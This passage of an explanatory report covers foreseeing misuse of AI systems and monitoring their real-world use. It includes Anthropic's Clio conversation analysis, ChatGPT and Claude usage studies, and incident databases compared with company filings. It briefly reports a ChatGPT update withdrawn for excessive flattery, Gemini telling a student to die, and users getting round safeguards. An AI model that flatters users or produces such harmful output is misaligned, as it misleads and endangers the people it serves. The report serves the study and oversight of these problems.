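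Measuring only the harm each model adds can hide a large total increase, a problem Ziosi and colleagues compare to boiling a frog. If each new model raises fraud by 10% over the previous one, no single release looks alarming, but fraud more than doubles after eight releases. Developers also choose different baselines, including their own last model and their competitors' models. A fixed baseline, such as the level of fraud in a particular year, would at least show the total increase.

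### A list with no end

People will always invent new misuses, but a provider does not need a separate defence against each one, because one safeguard can block several. Hiding urgency scores from non-clinical accounts stops the clerk from misusing them, and it would also stop a journalist or an insurance investigator who borrowed the clerk's login. The team can therefore stop listing misuses when new entries no longer lead to new safeguards.

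Published lists of AI risks can show a team risks it has overlooked, but Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that such lists may give a misleading sense of completeness. A team that checks every item on a general list may still never discuss something specific to its setting, such as overtime in radiology.

The reply is much weaker for general-purpose models because they have no small set of shared safeguards like the hospital's account permissions. Blocking all questions about software flaws, for example, would also stop the people who repair them. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that frameworks for anticipating misuse "remain immature", particularly for the most advanced systems. Guide words and similar techniques come from systems with clearer boundaries. They also find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. They class this mainly as a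 failure to put known ideas into practice, so better methods would solve only part of the problem.

### Likelihoods that are mostly guesses

The ranking in the table is less precise than it looks, because the chance of a ransomware attack is a guess. If the model raised that chance to 0.03 instead of 0.02, the added harm would be $1 million and ransomware would rank above fraud. No developer could distinguish between those two probabilities using only a few years of data.

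The FDA faced the same difficulty with medical devices. Because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, its guidance treats the severity of possible harm as the more meaningful basis for deciding what to fix. This works well when the remedy is easy. Replacing a blank space with the words "not yet read" is worth doing whether one night doctor in ten or one in a thousand would misread the blank. Severity alone is a poor guide when every remedy is burdensome, since almost any powerful system could contribute to severe harm.

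A developer can still use a rough estimate by stating it as a range and checking whether the decision changes within that range. If the same safeguard is worthwhile at both ends, the estimate is precise enough for the decision. If not, the developer knows which number to investigate, perhaps by testing how much the model helps people with the hardest step in the chain. Where no estimate is possible, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to keep tracking the risk rather than drop it because nobody can measure it.

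### Judging "foreseeable" after the event

European law requires providers to consider readily predictable behaviour. The hardest objection to this standard is that courts and regulators usually apply it after someone has been hurt, when the behaviour looks obvious. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out rate that outcome as more likely than people who don't, and are largely unaware that the knowledge has influenced them.

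Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect on judgements of blame in 1995. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants learned that the city had not taken the precautions and that the flood had happened, and most of them found the city's decision negligent. Kamin and Rachlinski also tried to correct the bias but did not significantly reduce it.

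A dated record of the analysis is a careful provider's best protection, because it shows which misuses the team considered, what the team knew about them and why it accepted some of the risks. The record can also be used against the provider, since an entry about administrators and staffing proves that the company foresaw the problem. A lawyer may prefer a short list for that reason, but ignorance is a poor defence when regulators ask what a manufacturer could have anticipated, and a team that avoids writing misuses down will find fewer of them.

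An investigator could reduce the bias by giving independent experts the provider's file from the day of release, without telling them what happened later. The experts would list the misuses they expected and the safeguards they would have required. It would be harsh to call the administrator's plan foreseeable if none of ten experts mentioned staffing, but if eight did, the provider should have anticipated it too.

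## Comparing expected use with actual use and harm

After release, a provider can check its predictions of how people would use its system, but only if someone keeps a record of the use and reads it. This is fairly easy for the X-ray tool, which logs the account, time and image for every request. A provider that expected requests only from the current queue can count those from the archive and find the clerk. Chatbot logs are harder to use because they contain millions of conversations, many of them private, and accounts and times alone don't show what users wanted.

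### Conversation analysis, step by step

Anthropic built a tool for this problem, first called Clio and now Anthropic Insights. Language models read the conversations, and researchers see only descriptions of groups of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out how it works. Suppose the hospital group does the same with 100,000 conversations from its booking assistant, which may arrange appointments but may not interpret scan results:

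1. **Ask one question of every conversation.** An analyst writes a question such as "What does the user want the assistant to do?" A model answers it in a sentence for each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. **Group similar answers.** Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means assigns each list to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats.
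3. **Drop small groups.** A group needs a minimum number of conversations and also of separate accounts, since one talkative person could fill a group alone.
4. **Describe each group.** A model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. **Audit the descriptions.** A model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
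6. **Arrange the groups** under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

People can check the results before they are shared. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside teams each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic's staff read every description of a group of conversations before passing it on. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly where a description revealed how users had got around safeguards.

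In the hospital's case, the analysis might find 82,000 conversations about booking, 11,000 about preparing for a scan, 6,000 from patients asking what a result means and 1,000 about other things. The hospital had not expected so many people to ask about results. Refusing is still right, but the refusal could include the phone number of a clinic that will explain the result.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

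Grouping conversations can also reveal misuse that is not visible in any single one. In one group, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was allowed, but together they exposed a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. For safety investigations like this one, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

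The privacy layers do not guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from synthetic chats in a local copy of the system. An outside team that examined the results of Anthropic's pilot could not reidentify any users.

### What the analysis cannot see

The minimum group size protects privacy by hiding rare uses, including dangerous ones. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular misuse, a sample of 250,000 contains about 25 examples, and a minimum of 50 would hide them all. Tamkin and colleagues accept that their method will not find an isolated case of extreme misuse and cannot prove a harmful use is absent.

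The log also cannot establish why someone asked a question or what happened afterwards. A question about which medicines are dangerous to take together could come from a nurse or from someone planning self-harm. If the booking assistant tells a patient when to stop eating, the log doesn't show whether the patient followed the instruction.

The wording of the question causes subtler errors. If an analyst asks what the assistant did wrong, the model will name a fault, however small, in every conversation. Anthropic removed all the results for one question in a University of Oxford study because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody is allowed to read the conversations. The outside teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but its users are more casual than Claude's, and some questions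 that worked there gave misleading results on the real data.

The group sizes are unreliable too. Roughly 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one group, and a second run on the same data would divide them differently. The descriptions also tend to emphasise the worst conversations in a group, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic strongly advises against using these groups to measure how common a harm is. A provider that wants a count should define its categories first and have a model sort every conversation into them, with "none of these" as an option.

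### What people use ChatGPT and Claude for

The largest published studies mostly use fixed categories. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that in 2025 OpenAI and a Harvard economist examined 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Of these messages, 28.3% were for guidance, 28.1% for writing and 21.3% for looking for information. In a separate classification, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to carry out a task, and 11% expressed something without requesting either. The researchers released results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

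Work's share of ChatGPT use fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, Gizmodo reported. If a company had tested ChatGPT mainly on office tasks in 2024, its tests would have focused on just over a quarter of actual use by the following summer.

One chatbot's usage figures don't reliably predict another's, because Claude's users differ from those of other chatbots. In Tamkin and colleagues' 2024 sample of a million Claude conversations, web and mobile app development was the most common use, at over 10%. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, software development as a whole made up more than a third of use in 2025, and education rose from about 9% to over 12% between January and August.

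Both companies have continued this work in 2026. OpenAI regularly updates its published figures, most recently for September. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% of the total after the company released a new image feature in April. Anthropic examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, from about 235,000 people.

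In Anthropic's pilot, a team at Stanford University found that more than half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. Users were most likely to delegate it when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. A provider that had assumed low-stakes use would have tested for the wrong kind of error.

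These figures depend on a model's guess about each message. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) instructs its classifier to count a request to rewrite a complaint to human resources as work, and a question about whether ice reduces pimples as not work. If a pharmacist asked the second question on behalf of a customer, it would be wrongly counted as not work.

Independent data offer a partial check. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and sorted them into OpenAI's and Anthropic's own categories to compare the results directly. People who donate their chats may leave out the embarrassing ones.

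The most important gap is in coverage of deployers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans, and Anthropic's pilot also excluded business customers, so neither would include a hospital's booking assistant built on either company's model. Anthropic (2026) does report separately on traffic from software that other companies connect to Claude. Anthropic also added a survey of users because it could not see Claude's effects outside their sessions.

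### Emotional support

People also confide in chatbots presented by their makers as general assistants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned users not to treat ChatGPT as a therapist because the conversations are not legally confidential, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*.

Estimates of how often people use chatbots for emotional or personal matters depend on the definition. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages in the 2025 ChatGPT study. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of Claude conversations involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship. False positives can distort shares this small. If a classifier caught 90% of the relevant messages and wrongly included 1% of all the others, the measured share would be 2.7% when the true share was 1.9%.

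A small share of use can still be a large number of messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is about 47 million. Even if the share stays the same, the number grows with the product, so a use that looked negligible in a trial with 1,000 people may need its own safeguards a year later.

In a randomised trial, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for harm among close to 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days. They assigned participants to personal, impersonal or unrestricted conversations, by text or in one of two voices. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that very heavy use went together with greater self-reported dependence. Participants decided how much to use the chatbot, and those prone to dependence may simply have used it more, so this result does not show that heavy use causes dependence.

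The comparison between voices is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the voices. Among people free to choose their topics, those given the more engaging voice made more small talk. A provider's design choices can therefore encourage a use it never advertised. In Anthropic's pilot, the Oxford team found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. This study had no random assignment, so either side may have influenced the other.

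The most serious cases are rarer. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 700 million weekly users, that is over a million people. Most of them may have been in distress before they used ChatGPT, and the figure does not measure how many it helped or made worse.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and added break reminders and parental controls. It also retrained its default model with advice from clinicians, and reported 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations. Anthropic added a classifier to detect signs of suicide risk and show links to helplines.

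OpenAI's percentage measures how well replies meet the company's own standards, which is different from measuring whether users were better off. Changing the product also causes problems once people rely on it. ITPro mentions that users complained after an update altered the chatbot's "voice".

### Matching recorded harm to company filings

Usage studies show what people do with a system, but seldom whether that use causes harm. To study harm, researchers use incident databases, which collect reports of it, largely from the news. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three of these databases into a list of 9,001 incidents since 2016, then asked whether the companies involved had warned of the kind of harm reported.

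The warnings came from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which listed companies must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and language models sorted both the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company had made an annual filing beforehand and another filing afterwards:

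| When filings disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and after it | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already mentioned harmful content in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet mentioned no such risk in its filings before or after.

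This pattern was general. The filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to the news environment, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Chance does not explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, prior disclosure was 54% for system failures and 29% for social harms, compared with actual figures of 62% and 1%. The size of the gap does depend on the number of risk categories. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social harms that went undisclosed fell from 98% to 58%.

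Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 58% of incidents when they provided the system, 38% when they both provided and deployed it, and 24% when they only deployed it. The rate was lowest when companies only deployed the system, even though deployers know the setting best. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products.

Filings show what a company disclosed to investors, which may differ from what it foresaw. A company could have predicted the harm to Turkish newspapers in detail and left it out because it would barely affect profits. A company could also get credit for foresight it never had, because the researchers accepted general warnings as matches. For example, they counted Microsoft's remark that "AI algorithms may be flawed" as a warning that covered its Bing chatbot inventing facts. Nearly half of the valid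 matches they sampled relied on general sentences like this one.

Disclosing a risk does not mean that a company has dealt with it. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, a higher share than any other large company in the study, but its drivers still used Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

The filings also suggest that companies rarely add a risk because of their own experience. Of the 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type involving the same company. Almost all of the 972 came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT had drawn attention to AI in general.

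### Intended use or misuse?

In the data that Allmendinger and colleagues released, each incident has a label for whether the harm came from a use within the system's purpose, from misuse, or from a use that the sources leave unclear. For misuse, a second label records whether the deployer, a user or an outsider was responsible. The paper gives no totals for these labels, so readers have to count them from the data. The coders did not judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which they considered a legal question.

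Malicious actors and misuse account for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched to filings. The sources often name no company in such cases, for example when a fraudster uses an unidentified tool to imitate a voice. The headline results therefore provide little information about malicious misuse. In a separate MIT overview of recorded incidents, a language model labelled about half as intentionally caused. Intention is an imperfect guide to misuse, because a company can also cause harm by deliberately using a system for what it was built to do.

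Fraud seems especially likely to be overlooked. Filings did not disclose the risk type in 42% of the matched cases of fraud and manipulation, mostly cases in which a user or outsider had misused the system. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, a 2025 study, compared model cards with recorded incidents. As Allmendinger and colleagues summarise it, the study found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. One plausible reason is that developers filling in a model card think first about how the model might fail, so they may overlook harm from a model that works properly, such as one that writes a convincing message for a swindler.

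Incident counts, like the crash totals for Tesla's driver assistance, do not show how much people used each system. The filings also omit private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### Why findings seldom reach the provider

Most problems with a system are never reported in a newspaper, let alone a filing. The deployer is usually the first to know, and the provider often doesn't hear about them. To find out why, NIST held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the obstacles that these sources described.

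Suppose a radiographer notices that night doctors are sending home patients whose X-rays carry no flag. Before the provider can change what those doctors see on the screen, it has to hear about the problem:

| What has to happen | What can prevent it |
|---|---|
| The hospital notices a pattern | It has no staff trained to monitor AI, and people ignore requests for feedback unless they are unhappy |
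| Someone recognises it as worth reporting | "AI incident" has no settled definition, and each database has its own criteria |
| The hospital finds the right recipient | Staff may not know where to report behaviour that is not a security flaw |
| It is allowed to share the evidence | Logs contain personal data, and much other information is proprietary |
| It wants to share the evidence | Reporting brings legal risk and little reward |

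Information about use has to pass through more companies if the provider built its product on another company's model. The model's developer does not know how people use it unless a deployer monitors the use and passes on what it learns. Developers may have promised business customers not to inspect their conversations, and those promises can also block sharing. Deployers also miss some use because employees use AI services through personal accounts.

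Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A patient's death might make the news, but fifty patients being sent home and called back the next morning would not, although the provider would learn more from those fifty cases about how often doctors misread the screen.

Rao and colleagues gathered opinions and published research but did not trace actual reports from hospitals or banks to see where they stopped. They show that the obstacles exist, but not which one a regulator should remove first. The duty to report serious incidents under the EU AI Act would help only partly, because providers report to the authorities, not to the public, and an early discharge that ends well is unlikely to count as serious.

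A contract could cover the milder cases without exposing patients' records by requiring each hospital to send the provider a monthly count of patients who went home before a radiologist had read their X-ray, split by whether the image was flagged. If 40 hospitals each sent home one unflagged patient a month this way, no hospital would be likely to notice a pattern, but the provider would see 480 cases a year.
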